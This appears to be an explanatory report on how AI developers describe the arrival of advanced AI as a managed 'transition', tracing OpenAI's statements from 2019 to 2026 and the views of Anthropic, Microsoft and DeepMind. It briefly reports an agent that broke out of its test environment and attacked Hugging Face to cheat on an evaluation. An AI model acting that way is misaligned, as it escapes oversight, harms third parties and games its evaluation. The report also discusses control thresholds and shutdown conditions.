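# Describing advanced AI as a managed transition, and what the description does to public expectations and support for governance

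## What does it mean to call the arrival of advanced AI a transition?

"Transition" is a common name for the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing some human work to matching, and then surpassing, people at most intellectual tasks. AI companies, research institutes and international bodies use the word, often after a verb such as "navigate" or "manage". It implies that the world will pass from one state to another and that people can steer the change.

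OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, writes that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", and wants society to adjust as the systems improve. Not everyone sees the arrival of advanced AI as a transition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects the same kind of machine but calls human extinction "the default outcome". It wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting machines smarter than people to act on human values.

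### AGI, superintelligence, timeline, takeoff

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. More precise definitions vary. OpenAI's charter, which METR, a research group that tests AI systems, dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes giving AI systems the cognitive test batteries that people take, with a score of 100% counting as AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, prepare for "Exceptional AGI", a system at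 least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects these definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general and that researchers should instead measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

These definitions disagree in practice. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against six families of definition. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance and failed under three other families. Under the economic definitions, the answer depended on missing evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last position rules out yes-or-no verdicts altogether. One person chose the definitions and did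 all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for newer systems, but it seems safe to conclude that the verdicts differ. The dispute continues: OpenAI declared "the AGI era" when it unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Information Age responded with an article titled *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term, once used in technical papers, has slipped in meaning.

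Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and changing the stated level can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey, which Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers gave dates for two milestones that sound nearly identical to a lay reader. The median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

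Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its length is a separate question from timelines, which are about when AI reaches some level. Someone can expect AGI to arrive late and takeoff to be fast, or the reverse.

### Four claims inside "a smooth transition"

Someone who says that the transition will be smooth may mean any of the following, or all of them at once:

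- Progress has no jumps. Each generation of systems is somewhat better than the one before, and nobody leaps far ahead of the trend.
- It is slow enough to follow, so that people can notice a change and respond before the next one.
- Institutions can manage it. Governments, courts and companies have the means and the will to keep the harm within bounds.
- It will happen whatever anyone does.

Shah and colleagues adopt a version of the claim about jumps, which they call approximate continuity. It holds that general capabilities will not jump as long as the inputs (computing power, data, research effort) grow fairly gradually. It allows sudden gains if they are rare, if each stays within a narrow skill, and if none takes a system from completely incapable to reliably capable in one step. They explicitly assume nothing about speed in calendar time, because AI systems that do AI research could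 make the inputs themselves grow very fast.

Progress can be free of jumps and still be much too fast to follow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that capability rises by one point whenever research effort doubles. With human researchers, effort doubles once a year, so ten points take ten years. Now suppose that AI systems do the research and each gain halves the wait for the next, so that the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, and the third three. Ten points then take just under two years, and the last five of those take about three weeks. A legislature that started writing a law after the first five points would barely have time to schedule a hearing before the other five arrived. Progress would still have no jumps, because each doubling of effort would add only one point.

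The mathematics behind this is hyperbolic growth. For the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, Shah and colleagues give

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ,

where A is the efficiency of the AI software, c is the computing power, θ is a constant and λ describes how much extra output comes from extra research input. The exponent γ equals λ − β + 1, with β standing for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When γ is above 1, every doubling of A takes less time than the one before. The invented case has γ = 2, which is steep. Whether γ is above 1 for real software research is unsettled, and Shah and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive; they plan for the possibility anyway.

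Much of the confusion comes from the word "slow". The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people in the field say "slow" when they mean "smooth". It traces the habit to the researcher Paul Christiano, who expected both a smooth takeoff and a distant AGI. The post tentatively argues that a smooth takeoff may be quicker, because developers can use steadily improving AI for AI research early on, whereas in a world of sudden breakthroughs that help comes only near the end. The argument is enough to show that we can't infer that a takeoff will be slow because it is smooth. An organisation can also use the language of transition without expecting slow change. Forethought, an Oxford research nonprofit, describes its subject in *About us* as how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent systems, and it expects a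 century of technological progress within years.

Following a change also requires knowing what to watch. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relays a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once somebody knows which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual to anyone at the time. According to the same post, people who expect a slower takeoff have more reason to build up the ability to steer governments and companies, and less reason to insist on getting every technical detail right in advance.

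Nor does "slow enough to follow" imply "institutions can manage it". Populations age slowly and very predictably, and governments still put off pension reform.

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is in tension with the claim that it can be managed. If it will come regardless, managing it can only mean adapting to it or, at most, influencing how it arrives. OpenAI writes that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable. The first claim is about what people can do and the second is about what they should want, so an argument against one does not refute the other. MIRI's demand for a halt makes sense only if a halt is possible. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which treats at least part of AI's course as a choice.

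### Forecast, recommendation, reassurance

An AI company that speaks of a gradual transition may mean that the change will be gradual, that it should be, or that nobody need worry. A doctor who tells a patient that the dose of a drug will come down gradually also predicts, prescribes and probably reassures in one sentence, but nobody needs to distinguish these because the doctor controls the dose. An AI company controls its own releases but not those of its competitors, so it matters which of the three it means.

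The forecast, the recommendation and the reassurance have to be judged differently. A sudden transition would refute the forecast, but the recommendation might still have been good advice that nobody took. The reassurance could be wrong even if the forecast is right, because a gradual change can still do great damage.

OpenAI's statement is a useful example because the company recommends a gradual transition but expects the change to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". The company also warns that success is far from guaranteed, so the full text is not very reassuring. A reader who remembers only the words "gradual transition" might still come away reassured, but a close reading of the text can't show whether readers do. That would require evidence from readers themselves.

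Forecasts can also be used to persuade. According to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026), Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and at 2028 or 2029 in the autumn. He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A statement can be both a sincere forecast and an attempt to move people, in this case towards alarm rather than calm.

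### Framing, and how researchers test for it

Framing means stressing some aspects of a subject over others, which may change how an audience judges it. For example, two forecasts could give the same date for advanced AI, but one could describe its arrival as "a passage we can navigate" and the other as "a race that nobody controls". The statements quoted so far show what organisations wrote, but not how the wording affected anyone. Researchers use survey experiments to study that effect.

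In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher recruits 1,000 people and randomly assigns half of them to read a short passage that presents advanced AI as a smooth, managed transition. The other half, the control group, read a passage of the same length on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the answers are the outcome measures. Because the groups are random, they should be similar in age, politics, prior fear of AI and everything else, apart from small chance differences. A gap in the answers too large to be explained by chance is therefore probably an effect of the passage. Comparing people who have read OpenAI's essays with people who haven't would not isolate the effect of reading them, because the two groups surely differed beforehand.

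If one group in an experiment reads a reassurance and another reads a warning, a difference in their responses shows that the texts have different effects, but not which text changed people's views. A text about a smooth transition may also combine a date, a promise of competent management and a hint that nothing can stop the process. If support for regulation then falls, researchers can't tell which of these was responsible unless further groups read each one separately. An experiment that varies only the date tests a message about timelines, which is one part of the "smooth transition" message.

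Researchers may also report "no significant effect". Suppose that in the hypothetical study 70% of the control group want a law requiring independent safety tests of AI systems, against 66% of those who read the passage. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (loosely, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about two. The result is "not significant" because that range includes zero, but it also includes a fall of nine points, which is large enough for a politician to notice. The study is too small to tell whether the passage changed support. If the true effect were four points, a study of this size would detect it about one time in four, and detecting it four times in five would take about 2,100 people per group.

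Some null results are informative. With 10,000 people per group and a difference close to zero, the confidence interval extends a little over one percentage point either way, which rules out a large immediate effect. But a survey experiment usually measures the effect of one text within minutes. Years of speeches and headlines, with opponents responding, may have a larger or smaller effect.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

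A message about advanced AI might change when people expect it to arrive, how much they worry, whether they support a particular policy, or what anyone does to prepare. Reports of public opinion tend to treat one of these effects as if it were another.

When people expect AGI, how much they worry about it, and whether they support a policy are separate outcomes, and none guarantees the others. The expected date is a year, while surveys usually measure worry on a scale. Support is approval of a specific proposal, and it can change a good deal with the proposal. A person who moves their expected date from 2045 to 2030 may be delighted, and a worried person who distrusts the government may oppose a law that is meant to help. Readers who are told that AGI is close and in good hands might even expect it sooner and worry less.

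Preparation, unlike public attitudes, consists of things in place before advanced AI arrives, such as laws in force, agencies with trained staff and rehearsed emergency plans. Survey questions about attitudes cannot measure it, so researchers have to check directly whether these things exist. A country's citizens could expect AGI by 2030, fear it and want it regulated, while their government employed nobody able to inspect an AI company's work.

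## How has OpenAI described the transition since 2019?

OpenAI's account of how advanced AI will arrive has changed several times since 2019. In 2023 the company recommended a gradual transition. By mid-2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the transition as gradual by nature and already under way. In November 2026 he called for limits on how far it goes.

### GPT-2 and staged release

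In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model, so withholding it would mostly allow time for discussion.

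In May 2019 OpenAI called the procedure "staged release", meaning "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each one so that people could assess its effects. It released a medium-sized model that month and a larger one in the summer. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its head start was short. There was some evidence for the worry about misuse. In one group of readers that Cornell researchers studied, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the samples. Detection software was right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought that practical use would require at least 99.9%. The company warned that misuse of the latest version, or a research partner's findings, could change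 its plan to release the full model within months, but the full release went ahead.

In March 2025 OpenAI described the GPT-2 episode differently. "We used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", the company wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment*. On that view, developers can only rehearse for the moment by treating today's systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI argued that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the passage about caution with the word "disproportionate" where it now has "outsized", so OpenAI apparently edited it.

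Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of the May 2019 update, objected. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said the GPT-2 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of the caution about the release rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

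The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In the announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and did not mention AGI. It did present the decision partly as practice, and it expected safety concerns to restrict publication more over time, which favours the company's later account. But practising on a weak model makes sense whether stronger ones arrive gradually or suddenly.

The two accounts lead to different policies. If OpenAI was too cautious with GPT-2, it should release systems sooner, but if the GPT-2 release was iterative deployment, then iterative deployment includes holding a system back until there is evidence about the previous one. Brundage feared that the 2025 version set a burden of proof under which only "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" could stop a release. OpenAI does not go quite that far, since it writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise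 and keeps the option of limiting a risky system to trusted users.

OpenAI also doesn't say in the March 2025 post when it changed its mind. It was already calling the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in February 2023, so it had held the new view for at least two years before announcing it.

### The argument of 2023

That phrase comes from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI set out the case for a gradual transition. The argument runs roughly as follows:

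1. Powerful AI will make the world change much faster, and people cope better with such a change in increments.
2. A gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, to try the systems, to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place. They can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".
3. They can't do all of this in advance, because the right decisions depend on the path that the technology takes, and most expert predictions have been wrong so far.
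4. Developers should therefore release a system, learn from its use, correct what goes wrong and then release a stronger one. That reduces the number of situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right".

OpenAI had some experience to support the third step. Its *Language model safety and misuse*, written after about two years of selling access to its models, reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. This is a company's report on its own products, but it is a good reason to want experience from actual use.

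The argument also depends on early releases making the transition more gradual, a premise OpenAI did not spell out. They clearly do so for the public, because if a company keeps its systems secret for five years and then releases the latest, everyone else encounters five years of progress at once. But a release schedule controls when people encounter a capability and only indirectly affects how fast capabilities grow. If early releases attract money and competitors, they could shorten the whole transition.

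In 2023, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if releases started to do more harm than good, for example by accelerating an unsafe race. It wanted independent audits before it released new systems, and it wanted governments to have insight into large training runs. It also thought that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that developers would probably have to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures".

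In *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that the development of superintelligence would be hard to stop because the cost of building it falls every year while the number of builders grows. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

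### "The takeoff has started"

Altman's dates then became more specific. In September 2024, he thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. A few months later, he was "confident we know how to build AGI", as quoted in TIME.

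In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The singularity is an old name for the point at which machines overtake people and progress becomes unpredictable. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return, so the metaphor implies that nobody can reverse the process.

Takeoff, in the usual sense, begins when AI reaches roughly human level. Altman claimed only that existing systems were "smarter than people in many ways", and OpenAI did not declare an "AGI era" until fifteen months later. He seems to have used "takeoff" to mean that some self-reinforcing processes had begun. AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and revenue from AI was paying for more computing infrastructure. He also suggested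 that robots might later build other robots.

The essay's best-known image is of progress as "one smooth curve". TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes the words leading up to it, in which "the singularity happens bit by bit" and humanity is climbing a "long arc of exponential technological progress". An exponential curve has no jumps and looks the same from every point on it. If something doubles every year, each year adds as much as had already accumulated, so the path ahead always looks steep and the path behind always looks flat. This may well explain why an enormous change could feel ordinary to the people living through it. It does not make the change manageable, since in this example the tenth year adds 512 times as much as the first.

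Altman did attach conditions. He wrote that the "best path forward might be something like" solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Living through the change would "probably" feel "impressive but manageable". He ended with a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." Wishing for a smooth transition suggests that he did not regard it as certain, but most of the essay still reads as a description rather than a wish. *Thanks For the Memos*, which quotes the essay at length in order to argue with it, took it as a request that governments leave OpenAI alone. Altman did not write that, and he wanted society to start discussing the "broad bounds" on what users may do with AI as soon as possible.

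This essay is the closest of OpenAI's texts to a plain "smooth transition" message. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts its readership at nearly 600,000, but that figure does not show what readers believed afterwards.

### How the predictions have fared

Altman's essay, as *Thanks For the Memos* quotes it, gave a milestone for each of three years:

- For 2025, agents able to do "real cognitive work", which in his view had already arrived and had changed programming for good.
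- For 2026, systems able to produce "novel insights", whose arrival he called likely.
- For 2027, robots that carry out physical tasks outside the laboratory, which he wrote only "may" arrive.

Altman's statement about 2025 was more a report than a prediction, since he made it in June of that year and in the past tense. It seems to be true. That November, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. This is OpenAI's own assessment and covers only one field. Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The attack, described in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), took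 real cognitive work.

The prediction for 2026 has probably come true too. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, briefly mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, and writes that it "seemingly" demonstrated that AI can make discoveries on its own. He doesn't say whether mathematicians have verified the proof, so it is too early to consider the matter settled. But Altman's wording was vague enough that a much smaller result would have satisfied it.

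In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The 2028 forecast leaves room for earlier success, but a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 would mean that OpenAI's expectation for that year was far too low, only weeks after it was made. Progress may still look like a smooth curve when plotted, but for a government that needs warning, it matters more whether developers can predict the next twelve months.

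It is too early to judge Altman's prediction about robots in 2027, and because he wrote "may", it won't be wrong whatever happens. He took even less risk in saying that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways because people will still love their families and swim in lakes, which *Thanks For the Memos* notes they also did in 1000 BCE.

### From constant daily life to a new industrial policy

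The November 2025 post kept the calm tone. OpenAI expected rapid progress in AI but thought day-to-day life would still feel "surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. Eight months earlier, the company had written that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. Both can be true if daily life changes little for some years and a great deal later. Still, a reader who had seen only the November post would have less reason to hurry. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about 40-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every ten weeks.

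OpenAI distinguished two schools of thought about who should steer the transition. If AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, society will have time to adapt, ordinary policy tools should work, and most uses of current systems should face minimal additional regulation. If superintelligence instead develops at a speed humanity has not seen before, "typical regulation" can't be expected to do much, and companies will have to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies of several countries. New legislation plays only a small part in either case. The company insisted on accountability to public institutions and asked whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach the ability to improve themselves.

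OpenAI's tone changed on 6 April 2026, when it published a policy paper of about a dozen pages. "Now, we're beginning a transition toward superintelligence", it wrote in the opening, quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy*. It defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. OpenAI also admitted that "no one knows exactly how this transition will unfold", a sentence quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*. According to The Decoder, the proposals include a public wealth fund, trials of a four-day week without loss of pay and higher capital gains taxes for top earners.

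In 2023, OpenAI wanted a gradual transition so that society could adjust incrementally. In 2025, Altman expected that society would not adopt a new social contract all at once, but that gradual changes would add up to something big. By April 2026, the company still called the change a transition but no longer thought that adjusting in small steps would be enough. On the page presenting its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it warned that "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

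OpenAI gave the public a modest role. It called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", wanted people to refine or challenge them through the democratic process, and offered research grants of up to $100,000. It also opened an inbox for comments, which it closed by 9 June after more than 400 responses. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) reports that critics suspected the proposals were a cover for avoiding regulation.

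Two months later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, again described the change as gradual in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, which "did not transform every household overnight". A few paragraphs later they predicted that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress, and that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research. The comparison may be a fair guide to how quickly households take up a new technology, but it is no guide to how quickly a technology improves when it does its own research, which electricity never did.

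Altman and Pachocki wrote that a good future "will not happen automatically". They also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and society's resilience could keep up.

### Altman's statements since July 2026

In a podcast interview in late July 2026, within days of the news about Hugging Face, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He expected the result to be "hugely positive". Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agent had been pursuing a task that people gave it and that OpenAI could still shut it down. The disagreement seems hard to settle. The singularity used to mean an unmistakable break, but if it happens gradually while life goes on as normal, any new capability can count as a sign that it has arrived.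 The order of OpenAI's announcements is also odd, because Altman put the start of takeoff in June 2025, while the company described the transition as "beginning" ten months later.

Sam Altman's statements became more guarded in the autumn. On 14 September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company. The next day, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI must set its pace based on safety, not business pressure. That month, the company paused training of its most capable models.

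The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October Altman told employees about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, a Brazilian newspaper's summary of that report, describes them. Governments could set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leading laboratories could merge their work in something like CERN, the European physics centre, or one company could use self-improving AI to shut out its competitors. Altman called the last "terrible" and seemed to favour the inspectorate. All of this comes second-hand from unnamed people who knew about an internal meeting.

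On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a system that does what people intend could be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal says the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what the system does. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

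As a basis for the thresholds OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, which means that it is as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. OpenAI was already using the measure in 2019, when GPT-2 scored 8.6 on one standard test, against a previous record of 99 and a human score of about 1 to 2. The measure is good for ranking models. It is less suited to limiting how far AI surpasses people, because on a test like that one people are already close to the best possible score, and a model has almost no room to surpass them. A limit relative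 to people would have to depend largely on the other evaluations.

The same essay contains the clearest reversal in the series. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if the price were that people lost control of what happens to them. They ask other leading developers for the same commitment. In 2023 they had argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They have not strictly contradicted themselves, since a developer can refuse to build something that it thinks others will build anyway. But if every leading developer made and kept this commitment, superintelligence might well never arrive, an outcome they had thought would require worldwide surveillance.

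Altman now also uses "gradual" for something he fears. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he and Brockman reject a gradual handover of control to AI. Altman also says it would be "very bad" if the world and the companies treated the next four years like the last four.

### What changed

| Text | Timeline | Pace | Who steers | What the public is to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | No date | Gradual if possible, quick in the final stages | Developers, with audits and government insight | Try the systems, adapt, agree on limits |
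| Altman, June 2025 | Superintelligence "close" | Already in takeoff, on a smooth curve | Developers solve alignment, society sets broad bounds | Adapt, start discussing the bounds |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Larger discoveries from 2028 | Fast for AI, slow for daily life | Leading companies and national agencies | Use AI on their own terms |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Transition beginning now | Too fast for incremental policy | The democratic process | Comment and propose policies |
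| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Much of OpenAI's research by AI in March 2028 | Depends on AI doing AI research | People and institutions, with an international body | Use a personal AGI, decide what is worth doing |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No date | Conditional on safeguards at each threshold | Developers under shared standards | Decide how much smarter than people AI may become |

In 2023 OpenAI described a gradual transition as something that developers and governments had to bring about. In June 2025 it described the transition as gradual because of the curve of progress itself, which meant no one had to act to make it so. The two descriptions can share most of their vocabulary and still lead a legislator to opposite conclusions about whether to act. From April 2026 on, OpenAI again wrote as if the outcome depended on what people do.

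OpenAI's position on slowing down changed in a similar way. The 2023 plan included slowing at critical junctures, but the June 2025 essay did not call for it. That November, OpenAI raised slowing again as an open question. In June 2026 it proposed giving an international body the power to slow development, and by the end of the year slowing was a condition it wanted every leading developer to accept. The 2026 texts revived the 2023 idea and added thresholds and a proposed way to measure them.

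The public's role has changed least. In most of these texts, its role is to use the systems, adapt to them and take part in a discussion. Altman made the largest and least specific request in the X post that accompanied the November essay, where he wrote that "soon society will have to decide how much smarter than people" AI should become (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He added that the details will matter a lot, but did not say who would ask society or how it would decide.

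## How do other companies, institutes and international bodies describe it?

Hardly any other organisation promises that advanced AI will arrive smoothly. The head of Anthropic expects a turbulent period, MIRI expects human extinction unless developers stop, and experts working for former presidents of the UN General Assembly have warned that its effects may be irreversible. The organisations also disagree about what will arrive, when, how fast and who can steer it, and most of all about whether people could decide not to build it.

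### Anthropic

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He took the image from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. The image is more comforting than the essay, because nearly everybody survives adolescence, whereas Amodei finds it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

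Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei imagines a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million such geniuses has appeared around 2027. The adviser would have to ask what the country wants, who might use it to destroy things or seize power, and what it would do to the economy. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one to two years away and sees a "very strong chance" of it within the next few years, though he allows that it could take considerably longer.

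Amodei uses the word "smooth" only for the growth of AI's abilities, which he describes as a "smooth, unyielding increase" that continued while the public's mood changed. He expects this growth to speed up, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and one generation of systems may be only a year or two from building the next on its own. He expects the effects on society to be rough and to lag behind. He thinks AI may surpass everyone within one or two years, while the disruption of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would take between one and five.

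He thinks stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, he argues, that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he doesn't see how anyone could convince them to stop when the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a halt. The argument depends mostly on enforcement, because the simplicity of the recipe would matter much less if governments could verify a halt and punish violations.

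Amodei's own proposal weakens the claim somewhat. He wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, which he expects to slow those countries by a few years. Democracies could use part of that lead to build more carefully. To take hypothetical figures, if the controls left an autocracy three years behind, developers elsewhere could take two extra years over safety and still finish first. Amodei calls this a "slight moderation", but two years is a long time if the decisive steps may come within one or two. And if control over chips can hold back a determined government for years, it could presumably help to enforce a wider agreement, though democracies would still have to bind themselves, which may be harder.

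By September 2026 he was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). This is compatible with the January essay if he means a modest slowdown among the leading companies. Someone who had read only the essay would probably have concluded that there was little point in asking for a slowdown.

Amodei thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, but he gives no number and doesn't show how he reached that judgment. He also reports that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and limited regulation. By his own account, then, people were not meeting his condition in the country where he thought it mattered most.

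### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, would rather change the kind of AI that gets built. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the superintelligence most people in the field imagine as an open-ended system that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human performance at everything. He says he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert who "has a reassuring answer" to how to keep such a system safe. Because the system would go on improving, people would have to keep solving the problem, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part.

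He proposes "humanist superintelligence" instead, meaning systems that tend to work in one domain, with limited autonomy and under human control. His best example is medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints a very difficult diagnostic case in every issue. Microsoft's system solved 85% of them, whereas doctors, by his account, solve about 20% at most. This is good evidence that a specialised system can be useful, though it comes from the company that built it. It doesn't show that Microsoft can keep more capable systems specialised. Another of his examples, a companion that helps everyone to learn, act and be productive, is not very specialised.

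Suleyman expects medical superintelligence "in the next few years" but gives no date for general superintelligence, because he would rather discuss the technology's purpose than its timing. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" but describes much the same thing when he acknowledges immense competitive pressure and worries that less safe kinds of superintelligence could develop faster than safer ones.

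He leaves the question of whether to build superintelligence at all more open than Amodei does. He wants people to understand the avenues "both towards and away from superintelligence", and writes that Microsoft will not build it "at any cost". He has apparently also named four conditions for switching a system off, all of which must hold without human involvement. Glenn (2026) lists them in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former General Assembly presidents: the system can improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously.

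Suleyman writes that humanist superintelligence will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. He may mean that the limits on autonomy make the system safe even if nobody solves alignment. If so, its safety depends entirely on whether a company under competitive pressure will keep those limits.

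### Google DeepMind and Meta

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describes AGI as something people must usher in. In a profile published in Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he was asked what it would take to win and answered that winning means "helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely and securely". He added that the future is "not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana".

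Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human would pass, so "human-level" here means the level of the best person who ever worked on the problem. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He says less about how fast progress will be after that, and his company's safety researchers leave open how fast it will be in calendar time.

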